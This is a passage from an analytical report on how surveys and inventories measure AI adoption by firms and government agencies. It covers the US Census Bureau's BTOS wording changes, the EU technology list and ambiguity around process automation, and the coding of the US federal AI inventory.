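Adding up the rows that involve learning doesn't give the learned share, because firms could tick several boxes. The nine rows add up to 160%, so the average firm ticked at least 1.6 of them. The share of AI-using firms that ticked machine learning, language models or both is 13.6% if every firm that ticked language models also ticked machine learning, and 25.0% if no firm ticked both. The totals for each box aren't enough to narrow this range.

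Even 25% would only be a minimum, because a firm that used ChatGPT to write its adverts could reasonably have ticked marketing automation and nothing else. Bonney and colleagues give this kind of answer as one reason the figures for machine learning and language models are so low, and add that some respondents may not have known what their software contained. The share of AI-using firms with a learned system could therefore be anywhere from 13.6% to 100%, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

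Respondents don't seem to have treated the terms as a hierarchy. Every large language model is a neural network, yet neural networks ranked second from last on the list, well below language models, so some firms must have selected the specific term without the general one. The Bureau deliberately included overlapping terms to catch firms that use different names for the same thing. That was a sensible way to find AI users, but it makes the answers very hard to sort.

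The RPA answers are the most puzzling. Relatively few firms selected RPA, but they were large and employed 29.6% of all workers at AI-using firms. That put RPA second by employment, behind data analytics at 32.9% and ahead of machine learning at 26.2%. Bonney and colleagues suggest that RPA use is concentrated in large manufacturers and other firms "that rely on robotics".

RPA has nothing to do with physical robots, though, and large banks and insurers with many scripted office processes would produce the same pattern. The paper may still be right about who ticked the box. If economists who work with the survey associate the label with robotics, a factory manager with welding arms may well have done the same. The 29.6% could therefore represent office scripts, scripts with a learned component, industrial robots or some mixture, and it shouldn't be used as an estimate of any one of these.

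In the supplement, 19.6% of the firms using AI also reported using it for operations that existing equipment or software had performed before. This group would include a lender that replaced its invoice robot with a language-model agent, but also one that replaced an older fraud score with a newer one, so the figure is at most a rough guide to how often learned systems replace rule-based ones.

### From "goods or services" to "any business function"

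Two years later the Bureau widened the main question. It had been working on new AI content since at least February 2025, the date of the US Census Bureau's *Draft Core and Supplemental Content (cycle 2)* (2025). In this draft the Bureau asked about AI in business functions such as accounting and marketing. Production was first on the list, and the Bureau had left a note beside it asking whether "core operations" would be a better name.

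They then ran two rounds of cognitive tests, which are interviews about how people understand a question, and finished on 20 June. The US Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025) describes the outcome to the Office of Management and Budget, which has to approve federal surveys. The new supplement would cover staff's own use of AI and functions beyond production. It would also replace the old list of technologies, to try to get clearer concepts and better answers.

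The main question was still inconsistent in the questionnaire that the US Census Bureau submitted with this request in July. The item on current use referred to "producing goods or services", but the item on the next six months referred to "any of its business functions". If the survey had gone out like that, it would have shown a large expected increase in AI use, mostly because of the wording. The final version, the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), uses the wider wording in both items.

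The Bureau introduced the new wording on 17 November 2025. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, puts the rate at about 10% just before the change and about 18% after it. A chart of the Bureau's data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows 17.3% for the first period with the new wording.

At about the same time, a government shutdown stopped data collection from 1 October to 13 November, according to the US Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, so some real growth went unrecorded. The old series had been rising by about a quarter of a percentage point a month, so the missing growth was less than half a point unless adoption suddenly sped up. The sample doesn't explain the change either, because the Bureau had drawn it in July and kept it until the following summer.

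The second supplement also began on 17 November, and the form's welcome page stated that it included questions about AI. That could have attracted businesses with AI use to report. But the supplement ended on 8 February 2026, according to the US Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), and the rate didn't fall afterwards. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports rates between 17% and 20% from December to May. The wording therefore probably caused nearly all of the jump.

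The case for the wider wording is that the old one excluded the business functions where firms mostly use AI. In the second supplement, 52% of AI-using firms used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in information technology. Production was among the least common functions. Respondents also seem to have disagreed about what the old wording covered. Some managers evidently counted marketing as part of production, because marketing automation was the top answer in the first supplement even though that question, too, was about "producing goods or services".

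The Bureau's statisticians explain that the old wording was deliberately narrow, to leave out simple tasks such as drafting e-mails. Bonney and colleagues had similarly defended the first results as a measure of "more direct and significant use". Under the new wording, a restaurant whose owner asked a chatbot for one menu description in the past two weeks counts the same as a bank that scores every payment. The change also broke the series just when language models were spreading quickly.

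The wider wording is still better for most purposes, because respondents interpreted the narrower question in different ways, so it didn't reliably measure direct and significant use either. But the wider wording may count more rule-based automation as well as more language models. The lender's invoice robot does nothing to produce a loan, so even a manager who thought of it as AI could have left it out before. The same manager would now include it, because accounting is a business function. A measured rate of 17.3% also no longer guarantees high specificity, which could in principle be as low as about 80%.

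Joining the two series by multiplying the old figures by about 1.7 would be a mistake, partly because the ratio differs between firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts the rate by firm size. For companies with at least 250 employees, it rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% the following February, a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio would probably also have been different in 2023, when fewer office workers had an AI assistant to draft their emails.

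### The second supplement

The second supplement replaced the list of technologies with a grid of 15 business functions, each answered yes, no or don't know. The Bureau's note to the Office of Management and Budget mentions a separate item "focused on AI techniques", but no such item appears in the final questionnaire or either draft. The Bureau therefore stopped asking AI users about technology, apart from one question on whether employees had used generative AI. The help text for the main question still lists data analytics and decision-making systems.

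The generative AI question is clearly better than the old list for measuring use of general-purpose models. It names products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which a manager can recognise without knowing how they work. But it covers only use by employees, so a firm that runs a language model on its website with no staff involved could truthfully answer no.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Of these firms, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. In 23% of all firms, employees used AI for work tasks. Bonney and colleagues' poster on the same data reports that the most common task for generative AI was writing or editing, at 85%, followed by searching for information, at 50%.

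More firms reported AI use by their employees than reported using AI themselves. Part of the gap may arise because the main question covers two weeks and the one on employees covers six months. But according to the paper, staff also sometimes use AI where the firm reports no use of its own, and some firms use AI without staff using it for their tasks. Firms with either kind of use therefore make up at least 23% of the total.

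Firms that reported AI in a business function but no use by employees can help separate rule-based automation from learning. Fraud scores, website chatbots and invoice scripts fit this pattern, but language-model assistants mostly don't. An analyst with the individual responses could use the number of these firms as a rough upper limit on how many AI-using firms have only narrow or rule-based systems.

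The surveys so far compare as follows:

| Survey | What it covered | Firms | By employment | "Do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 ABS | Any of five technologies, "AI" not mentioned | Under 6% | About 18% | Left out |
| 2019 ABS | AI by name, with a definition | 3.2% | 12.6% | Left out |
| BTOS, February 2024 | AI in producing goods or services | 5.4% | Nearly 9% | Included in total |
| BTOS, November 2025 to January 2026 | AI in any business function | 18% | 32% | Included in total |

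### "Super Intelligence" and the next revisions

The rate under the wider wording kept rising through 2026. In the Kent Applied chart, 24.6% of businesses used AI from 21 September to 4 October, up more than seven points in under a year. Because the question stayed the same throughout, this is better evidence of growth than any comparison of rates from before and after November 2025. Growth was also widespread. In the release of 22 October, the average over six surveys was 40.7% for companies with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with one to four. The lowest rate, 21.1%, was for businesses with five to nine employees.

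That series has also changed since. From 19 October the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. President Trump had signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

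When the name changed, the question also began listing uses instead of techniques such as machine learning. The uses include "SI-powered forecasting or pricing" and generative SI for marketing or coding. The first results were due on 5 November, and Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026) reports another release on 19 November.

The new question could raise or lower the rate. Managers who would have called a scripted robot or a chatbot subscription AI may hesitate to call it super intelligence, which would remove some false yes answers in the first case and some true ones in the second. The more concrete examples could also remind people of uses they had forgotten. A sudden rise or fall in October 2026 may therefore not reflect a change in what businesses do, and it would be safest to treat that month as a second break in the series.

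Earlier in September the Bureau had proposed further revisions. According to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), the Bureau wants to repeat the AI supplement with small changes and move three AI questions into the regular survey, one about generative AI and two about AI's effects on the total number of employees and on new employees. It is also considering publishing supplement data more than once a year.

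A regular question on generative AI would let data users track general-purpose models separately from everything else that managers call AI. But under the proposal, the Bureau would ask it only of businesses that report using AI. This would miss firms whose managers answer no to the main question while staff draft letters with ChatGPT, and the second supplement suggests that such firms are fairly common. Firms that report using AI but not generative AI would still be a mixture of those using fraud scores and those using scripts. The Bureau could fix the first problem by asking every business about generative AI, which would make the form slightly longer. To separate fraud scores from scripts, it would need to add a question about technique.

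## Reading the European and other national surveys

Statistical offices in the EU ask firms about eight technologies rather than about AI in general, and count a firm as an AI user if it reports using at least one. Unlike the main US question, the separate items give some information about which kinds of system firms have. Process automation was narrowly the most common until 2023, but tools that read or produce text and images have been well ahead since then.

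### The list and the counting rule

Eurostat coordinates the survey, and national offices run it every year. The 2025 survey sampled 157,000 firms from a population of about 1.53 million with ten or more staff (Eurostat, 2025). It excludes farming, mining and finance, so the lender would never receive the form, but a wholesaler with the same invoice robot could.

The headline rate mostly describes small firms, because each firm has equal weight and 83% have fewer than 50 staff. In 2021, 28% of large firms used AI, compared with 6% of small ones, but large firms were so few that they made up only about 11% of the firms using AI.

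The current list is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025), which sets out what national offices must collect for 2026. The table compares that list with the 2021 list in Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024).

| Technology on the 2026 list | On the 2021 list? |
|---|---|
| Analysing written language, such as text mining | Yes |
| Converting speech into machine-readable form | Yes |
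| Generating written or spoken language, or program code | Yes, but without code |
| Generating pictures, video or sound | No |
| Identifying objects or people in images or video | Yes, but images only |
| Machine learning for data analysis | Yes |
| Automating workflows or assisting in decisions, such as AI-based RPA | Yes |
| Moving machines by autonomous decisions | Yes |

A shop that makes posters with an image generator and a carmaker that uses all eight technologies count equally as AI users. In 2021, 8% of firms ticked at least one box and 3% ticked at least two, so roughly 60% of users ticked only one. A non-user that misunderstands a single item can therefore be counted as a user fairly easily.

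The earliest version of the list had four items, according to item codes in AllThatStats' *Artificial intelligence by NACE Rev.2 activity*, a data service's copy of Eurostat's table notes: chatbots, service robots, big-data analysis with machine learning, and big-data analysis with natural language processing. Under that list, a firm could have counted as an AI user because it had a menu chatbot with preset replies. The 2021 list dropped chatbots as a separate item, which probably removed some rule-based systems, but it added the item on process automation.

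Changes to the list also affect measured growth rates. The 2021 list had no option for a firm whose only AI was a picture generator, but the current one does. Hardly any firms had such a tool in 2021, so adding the option mainly kept the survey up to date with the technology. But some of the rise in the year it was added may have been use that the old list would have missed.

### AI-based robotic process automation

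In 2021 process automation was the most common of the seven types of AI in the European survey, used by 3% of all firms and 15% of large ones. The item's name differs from that of an ordinary scripted robot only by the words "AI based". It was still first in 2023, at 3.0%, narrowly ahead of text analysis at 2.9% and machine learning at 2.6%.

A careful respondent could tell AI from rule-based automation on the form used by Luxembourg's statistical office. STATEC's *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (2025) opens its AI section with a definition that mentions text mining, computer vision, speech recognition, language generation, machine learning and deep learning. A script that copies invoice details between screens uses none of these. The form is meant for the IT manager or a senior colleague, and it explicitly excludes people who only do accounts.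 Respondents who fit that description should know more about their software than many BTOS respondents do.

The wording of the item is much less helpful. Luxembourg's form has footnotes explaining apps, web scraping and radio-frequency tags, but none explaining how AI-based RPA differs from ordinary RPA. The item also covers technologies "assisting in decision making", a description that also fits an if-then credit check. In the regulation, AI-based RPA is an example of the category, but Luxembourg's form puts the term in brackets without "such as", so a reader could take it as the name of the whole category.

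The form also has only one item that mentions RPA, and it is in the AI section, so a manager who has installed scripted invoice robots has nowhere else to report them. There are separate questions about resource-planning, customer-management and business-intelligence software and about data analytics, so a manager can report those without calling them AI.

A later question about what firms use AI for is clearer. Its examples include "invoice processing based on machine learning", which would exclude a rule-based script. But only firms that have already ticked a technology see that question, and those that answer no to every purpose still count in the headline rate.

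Eurostat's *European businesses statistics compilers’ manual for ICT usage and e-commerce in enterprises* (2023) is meant to help national offices translate the model questionnaire and apply the same concepts. It covers the 2022 survey, which asked about robotics but, going by the manual's summary of its topics, not about AI. Distinguishing AI from rule-based automation is a known problem among people who work on these surveys. *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a set of slides from a symposium of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists "background automation" and the difference between algorithms and AI among the difficulties of measurement.

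The published totals limit how much the RPA item could have inflated the EU rate. If every firm that ticked it in 2023 had only scripts and ticked nothing else, removing those firms would cut the rate from 8.1% to 5.1%. If they all correctly ticked another item too, removing the RPA answers would change nothing. The equivalent range for large firms in 2021 is much wider, from 13% to 28%. National offices could count exactly how many firms ticked only this item, but Eurostat can't, because it receives totals rather than individual answers.

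Even rare mistakes on each of the seven items could have added up to much of the EU rate in 2021. Results from countries with low adoption also limit how common such mistakes could have been. In Romania, only 1% of firms ticked any item, so even if all of them were mistaken, fewer than 2% of Romanian non-users gave a false yes.

This is less reassuring about Denmark, where the rate was 24%. Firms can mistake scripted robots for AI only if they have them, so false reports of AI use are probably more common where firms have more of this software. An analyst who assumed the same specificity in every country would then overstate the real difference in AI use between highly and lightly automated economies.

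The same ambiguity affects research on productivity. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for the European association of chambers of commerce, examines AI adoption across countries from 2021 to 2025. She finds that image recognition and AI-based process automation have the most significant links with higher labour productivity. If some of the firms counted as using AI-based process automation were running ordinary scripts, that result may partly reflect the benefits of rule-based automation, and it would be weak evidence about how learned systems affect productivity.

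### The rise of text and images

The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025), a news report on the EU results, gives the share of businesses using AI as 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. The figures for individual items below come from EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* for 2024 and The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* for 2025. The 2023 item figures are the 2024 figures minus the reported increase.

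| Share of EU firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed AI technology | 8.1% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Analysing written language | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.8% |
| Generating language | 2.1% | 5.4% | 8.8% |
| Converting speech | 2.6% | 4.8% | 7.2% |

Generating pictures, video or sound came second in 2025, at 9.5%. Process automation was no longer among the leaders.

General-purpose models are by far the most likely cause of this shift. Text mining is decades old, and nothing about the older software explains why its use would quadruple in two years. Chatbots that summarise documents became cheap and familiar over the same period. If a firm's staff paste contracts into a chatbot and ask for the main points, its manager would be right to report that the firm uses AI to analyse written language.

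The items classify systems by their inputs and outputs, so they don't directly measure the use of general-purpose models. A narrow classifier that sorts complaints by topic counts as text analysis, just as a large language model does. A respondent who reads the item broadly might also include a filter that flags e-mails containing the word "refund". The item on generating language mentions speech synthesis, which covers the voice on an automated phone line.

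A firm may also tick several items for a single product. An assistant that reads documents, drafts letters, transcribes meetings and makes pictures covers four of the eight items. In 2025, the shares of firms ticking the four most common items add up to 37.3%, but only 20.0% of firms used any AI, so the average firm using AI ticked about 1.9 of the four. Adding the items together would therefore count many firms more than once.

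The published totals put the share of firms that use AI to generate content between 9.5% and 18.3%, or between 48% and 92% of AI users. The lower figure applies if every firm that generated language also generated pictures, video or sound, and the higher figure applies if no firm did both. Firms that use a language model only to summarise documents would have to be added, and firms whose only generated content is a synthetic phone voice would have to be subtracted.

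More firms report using AI to generate pictures, video or sound than to generate language, which is odd because the best-known assistants mostly produce text. Perhaps many managers see "written language" in the first item, on text analysis, and tick that for their chatbot instead of the third item, on language generation. If so, the third item understates how many firms use AI to write, and the text-analysis figure is a better guide to the spread of language models than its name suggests.

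### Results for 2026

Eurostat usually publishes EU-wide results in December or the following January, but several countries have already released their own for 2026. The table uses Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) for Germany, Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026) for Finland and Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) for Latvia. The German figures for individual technologies come from Knauth's *Befragung zu IT-Technologien* (2026), which gives them as shares of AI users. The table shows them as shares of all firms.

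| Country | Any AI, 2025 | Any AI, 2026 | Analysing text, 2026 | Generating pictures, video or sound, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 26% | 37% | About 20% | About 22% |
| Finland | 38% | 55% | 44% | 35% |
| Latvia | 12.2% | 18.5% | 13.8% | 11.8% |

All three rates rose by more than 40% in a year, and the same two technologies lead in each country. These results also put a tighter limit on how many firms count as AI users only because of a scripted robot. In Finland, 44% of firms reported using text analysis, so at most 11% qualified through other items alone. If all of those firms used only scripts, they would make up a fifth of AI users. The same calculation gives about a quarter for Latvia and about 41% for Germany, where generating pictures, video or sound is the most common use.

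These are worst cases, because many of the remaining firms must have image recognition, speech recognition or other learned systems. They depend on respondents having understood the text-analysis item. Even so, any confusion the RPA item caused in 2021 can't explain most of the Finnish rate in 2026.

Finland's statistical office warns that its figures give a good picture of how common AI is but contain some uncertainty because the concept is ambiguous. The office also asks firms whether they have written guidelines or practices for using AI. Only 27% of firms do, so at least half of those using AI have none. This suggests that much of the use is informal, although a small firm can use AI heavily without writing a policy.

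The 2026 survey adds a question, absent from Luxembourg's 2025 form, on whether the cloud services a firm pays for include AI that generates text, images, video, audio or code. This describes general-purpose models better than anything on the list of eight technologies, and managers can check their answer against an invoice. The question misses free chatbots and models that a firm runs on its own computers, so it will probably give a lower bound on the use of generative AI. The answer also doesn't affect the headline rate, so a firm that pays for a generative service but ticks none of the eight technologies still counts as a non-user. The number of such firms would be a useful measure of how many AI users are wrongly counted as non-users.

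Surveys outside the official system can give very different numbers for the same country. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), a September release from the German digital industry's trade association, reports 57% adoption, 20 points above the official rate. The official rate grew by 11 points in a year, so a few months between the surveys can't explain the gap. Most of it must come from which firms took part and what they were asked. The official rate was 73% for the largest firms and 33% for those with 10 to 49 staff, so a sample with more large firms would produce a considerably higher total.

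The European Commission has also published a figure that includes rule-based software by design. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports on a Eurobarometer poll in which 42% of small and medium-sized firms and "mid-caps", the next size up, used "AI and algorithmic management". Algorithmic management covers digital systems that help managers with tasks, schedules and staffing, which only sometimes use AI. A shift planner that follows fixed rules would count. The 42% is therefore not an AI adoption rate, and comparing it with Eurostat's 20% would suggest growth that may not have happened.

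### Why Europe's rate is higher than America's

Surveys of workers find more use of AI in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms find the opposite. In a comparison for the St. Louis Fed, Alexander Bick and colleagues attribute most of this contradiction to differences in the questions. The old BTOS question covered only production, while the European survey covers any business purpose. This matters because only about 21% of EU firms that use AI use it for production, according to a follow-up question in the European survey, compared with 35% for marketing or sales, 31% for organising business processes and 23% for accounting.

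Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. In early 2025, about 7% of US firms used AI in production, more than the EU average of about 4% and behind only Austria and Sweden. Bick and colleagues applied the European relationship to the US figure and estimated that about 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose, which is close to the Dutch rate.

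When the Census Bureau widened the question in November 2025, the rate rose to 17%. The direction of the change supports the explanation, but 17% is half of what the economists had predicted. The gap is even larger if we account for the growth in US production use in the meantime, because the same method predicts 45.4% when it starts from the October 2025 figure of 10%.

Bick and colleagues consider two reasons for the remaining gap. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten staff, but excluding them from the US figures makes little difference. They give more weight to the question format. The US question is general and gives a few examples, while the European one covers eight technologies one by one, which may remind respondents of uses they would otherwise forget. As evidence, they note that the Census Bureau's two AI supplements, which covered longer lists of technologies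 or functions, found higher rates.

That is plausible, but a longer list can also produce more false yes answers. Bick and colleagues treat the difference as AI that the US survey missed, but some of it may be software that the European survey shouldn't have counted. The Finnish results suggest that scripts can't be a large part of the difference by 2026, so their reading is probably mostly right.

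The prediction may also have started from the wrong number. European firms choose their uses of AI from a list that has separate options for marketing and accounting. The old US question offered only production, and some managers apparently counted marketing under it. If half of the 7% was marketing or office work that a European firm would have listed elsewhere, a five-fold ratio gives about 17%, which would close the gap. Nobody has measured that share, so this shows only that the prediction is very sensitive to it.

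The US question also covers only the past two weeks, while the European one covers current use in general. A firm that uses AI once a month to prepare its accounts could answer yes to the European survey but, in most two-week periods, no to the US one. Together these differences make it unwise to rank the United States against European countries by their published rates, even though both surveys now cover every business function.

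### Questions that separate techniques

Some surveys split AI in ways that the EU list does not. Germany's innovation survey has listed knowledge-based systems, which include expert systems, as a separate item. Definitions differ on whether these systems count as AI, so an analyst can include firms that ticked only that item to match the OECD's definition, or exclude them to count only learned systems. However, a manager could easily misread "knowledge-based system" as meaning the company's internal wiki.

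Researchers with access to individual answers could also use the EU list to approximate the split between "core AI" and generative AI in the Danish research that Castellacci cites. They would put firms that generate language, code, pictures, video or sound in one group and all other AI users in another. This would misclassify a firm that uses a language model only to summarise reports. The second group would also still mix fraud scores with any scripts that respondents had mistaken for AI.

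The simplest approach is to ask about generative AI by name, as the EU already does in its household survey. According to the ITU slides, that survey asks people whether they use generative AI, what for and, if they don't, why not. The survey of firms has no equivalent apart from the new item on paid cloud services, so the EU currently measures how many people use general-purpose models more directly than how many firms do.

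## Counting applications instead of firms

A survey can measure how many firms have a given kind of system, but not how much of their AI is of that kind. Suppose an economy has 100 firms, each running nine scripts and one language-model application. A survey that listed both kinds would find that every firm uses both. It would find the same if each firm ran one script and nine language-model applications, although language models' share of applications would have risen from 10% to 90%.

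Castellacci argues for counting applications partly because characteristics such as the type of technology, or whether the firm built or bought it, belong to each application rather than to the firm. He suggests that averaging over all of a firm's applications may partly explain why estimates of AI adoption and its effect on productivity vary so widely.

Most of the studies Castellacci reviewed can't show what is in that portfolio. Of the four that compare types of AI, one compares generative AI with everything else, another with predictive AI, and a third with "core AI", while the last reports language models separately from AI as a whole. None of the four has a category for hand-written rules. Castellacci mostly blames the available data. For example, patents identify only the firms that develop AI, and records of a single vendor's product identify only the firms that buy it.

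When counting applications, it is hard to decide where one ends and the next begins. Castellacci describes how the consultancy KPMG applied an AI assistant that SAP sells with its business software to 200,000 pages of records from past software migrations. He treats this as one application. Someone who counted by task might list checking code and planning conversions separately, which would give general-purpose models even more weight.

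### Coding public lists of AI systems

Castellacci tried his approach on three public lists, sorting applications into analytical AI, which predicts, classifies or scores from structured data; perceptual AI, which interprets images, sound or sensor readings; and generative AI. Analytical and perceptual systems are mostly narrow learned systems, and generative ones are mostly general-purpose models. The match is imperfect because an agency can use a language model just to sort complaints by topic.

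| List | Applications coded | Analytical | Perceptual | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory, 2025 | 1,140 | 46.6% | 16.5% | 36.9% |
| Company cases from the World Economic Forum | 33 | 57% | 18% | 25% |

The company cases are weak evidence about companies in general. The World Economic Forum and the consultancy Accenture chose them because they had a demonstrated impact. There are also only 33 cases, so reclassifying one moves a share by three percentage points. Castellacci had a language model propose a code for each case, then checked the codes against the descriptions. The third list, a British register with 141 records, was too small for him to calculate shares, so he used it only for examples.

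His scheme also has no category for rule-based systems. An if-then credit check would count as analytical AI because it classifies applicants from structured data. He put the digital assistant of HMRC, the British tax authority, in the analytical group, and he would probably have put a menu chatbot with preset replies there too. The analytical share is therefore best read as narrow learned systems plus any rule-based systems on the lists.

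The federal figures cover less than a third of the inventory's 3,611 entries. Castellacci coded only entries that included the topic, the technology and whether the agency had built or bought the system. He also left out entries labelled "natural language processing" or "agentic AI", because neither label corresponds to one type of technology. That is reasonable for his purposes, but many of those entries probably run on language models.

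His other figures limit how much this can matter. About 1,590 entries, or 44% of the inventory, stated how the agency had obtained the system, so some 450 of these went uncoded. The coded entries include about 421 generative applications. The share using a general-purpose model would be about 26% if none of the 450 did, and about 55% if all of them did. The published 36.9% is well inside that range, but the published totals don't show where the true figure lies.

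### The US federal inventory

Federal law requires civilian agencies to list their uses of AI every year. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, a report by the think tank Brookings (2026), counts 41 agencies in the 2025 lists. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't take part.

Most of the entries describe systems that agencies were not yet using in normal operation. According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, 1,040 were deployed, 440 were pilots, 1,479 were still in development or being bought, and 314 had been retired. The remaining 338 had no usable stage listed. A measure of deployed AI should therefore start from the 1,040 deployed entries, which are 29% of the headline total.

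The inventory's "AI Classification" field makes it unusually useful for separating techniques. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compared three editions and found that the question about techniques changed each year. In 2023 agencies described techniques in their own words, in 2024 there was no such question, and in 2025 agencies chose from a fixed list. The share of entries naming a technique rose from 44.4% in 2023 to 99.3% in 2025.

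Das and colleagues and Castellacci between them name six options: classical or predictive machine learning, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), computer vision, natural language processing, generative AI and agentic AI. None describes hand-written rules. This is consistent with the federal definition, which excludes rule-based automation, but it makes mistakes hard to find. An official who lists a scripted robot by mistake has to either leave the field blank, which hardly anyone did, or give the robot a label meant for something else.

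The options also overlap. A language model that summarises public comments is generative AI and also does natural language processing, and if it files the summaries by itself, someone might call it agentic. Das and colleagues point out that the fixed labels give less information than the free text of 2023, where agencies named methods such as regression or convolutional neural networks (a standard design for recognising images). The names of entries don't help much either. Government Executive (2026) mentions one called "VA VoiceBot for Call Center Modernization", which could be anything from a spoken menu to a language model.

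Das and colleagues give the shares of some techniques by topic, and AI Analytics gives the number of entries on each topic. Multiplying them gives approximate counts:

| Topic | Entries | Technique | Share of topic | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 758 | Classical machine learning | 70.2% | 532 |
| Information technology | 394 | Generative AI | 58.2% | 229 |
| Law enforcement | 285 | Computer vision | 24.2% | 69 |
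| Health and medical | 272 | Computer vision | 27.9% | 76 |
| Energy and environment | 131 | Classical machine learning | 54.4% | 71 |
| Cybersecurity | 53 | Classical machine learning | 53.8% | 29 |

The science row shows how much Castellacci's sample differs from the full list. His sample contains at most 194 analytical applications in science, so at least 330 or so of the 532 are missing. This is probably because agencies had to state how they obtained a system only if it was a pilot or already deployed, and many scientific entries were neither. The requirement tilts his sample towards systems in use, which helps when measuring deployed AI, but it also means that his percentages shouldn't be applied to all 3,611 entries.

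Many of the scientific entries come from NASA, which listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* attributed the increase to changes in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research and development, and said actual use had not changed much. NASA's entries alone were enough to make science the most common topic in the inventory. The inventory grew by 69% between 2024 and 2025, or by about 51% without NASA.

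Even the 69% increase depends on which 2024 total is used. The 2024 list had about 1,700 entries when first published, and late submissions raised it to 2,133, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*. Measured from the earlier total, federal AI use more than doubled in a year, as some news reports said.

One system can have more than one entry. PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, has two entries in 2025 because two parts of the Justice Department reported it. Das and colleagues use it as an example of inconsistent risk labels, since only one of the two called it "high-impact". Counting both entries overstates the number of systems by one, but it may well give the right number of applications if the two offices use the scores for different purposes.

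### Entries that were not AI

Because agencies were instructed to include doubtful cases, some entries probably contain no AI by the federal definition. The best evidence on how often this happens predates that instruction. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published a review of inventories for fiscal year 2022. Twenty agencies had listed 1,241 uses, and 15 of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors.

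Two departments had listed things as AI that they later decided were not. The State Department removed 15 of its 71 entries (21%) for this reason. The Department of Homeland Security had 21 entries, two of them about cybersecurity, and FedScoop's *DHS's initial AI inventory included a cybersecurity use case that wasn't AI* reports that the GAO found one of those two did not qualify.

Based on these cases, the known error rate across all agencies is at least a little over 1%. The true rate could be higher, because GAO reported the entries that departments themselves had reconsidered and didn't inspect the software behind all 1,241. State's rate may be closer to what a thorough check would find elsewhere, or State may have been careless the first time. If 21% of Castellacci's coded federal applications were not AI and all of them were in the analytical group, narrow learned systems would fall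 from 63% of the sample to about 42%, and the generative share would stay at 37%.

That calculation is deliberately pessimistic, and an entry that isn't AI could be an ordinary database rather than rule-based automation. Agencies also had less guidance in 2022, and the current definition should have removed the most obvious mistakes. But officials still often have to classify software that somebody else wrote. According to Castellacci, agencies built 52% of the analytical applications themselves, but only 15% of the perceptual ones.

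### Language models that the list leaves out

The inventory also has a bias in the opposite direction, which mainly affects general-purpose models. The Office of Management and Budget decided that listing every use of common commercial software separately would not be feasible. It drew up a list of 20 common uses that agencies may report collectively, unless a use is high-impact. An agency can report each common use once, however many offices have it.

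People now commonly use a language model for at least seven of the 20: writing first drafts, improving written text, summarising long reports, transcribing or summarising meetings, getting help inside a word processor, generating code, and searching an agency's own information. Others, such as planning travel routes and unlocking a phone by face recognition, use different technology.

The answers are in a separate file that records whether each agency has a given use but contains nothing about individual systems. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies in that file named Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on language models. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39.0% in 2024 to 86.7% in 2025. Some of that rise is probably real, but the new format must account for some of it too, because an agency could now answer yes once where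 it previously had to file an entry for each use.

The main inventory could be missing a considerable amount of AI use. According to FedScoop, a White House budget official told a conference in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. An assistant with 10,000 users may have no entry of its own in the inventory, even though a tool for mapping plover habitat has one.

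If all 45 agencies used a language model for all seven jobs, and each job at each agency counted as one application, there would be 315 more applications of general-purpose models. Adding these to Castellacci's sample would raise the generative share from 37% to 51%. Counting each office separately would raise it further, and leaving out agencies that don't do all seven jobs would lower it. This rough correction suggests that the omission matters more than any likely number of scripts wrongly listed as AI, at least for the general-purpose share.

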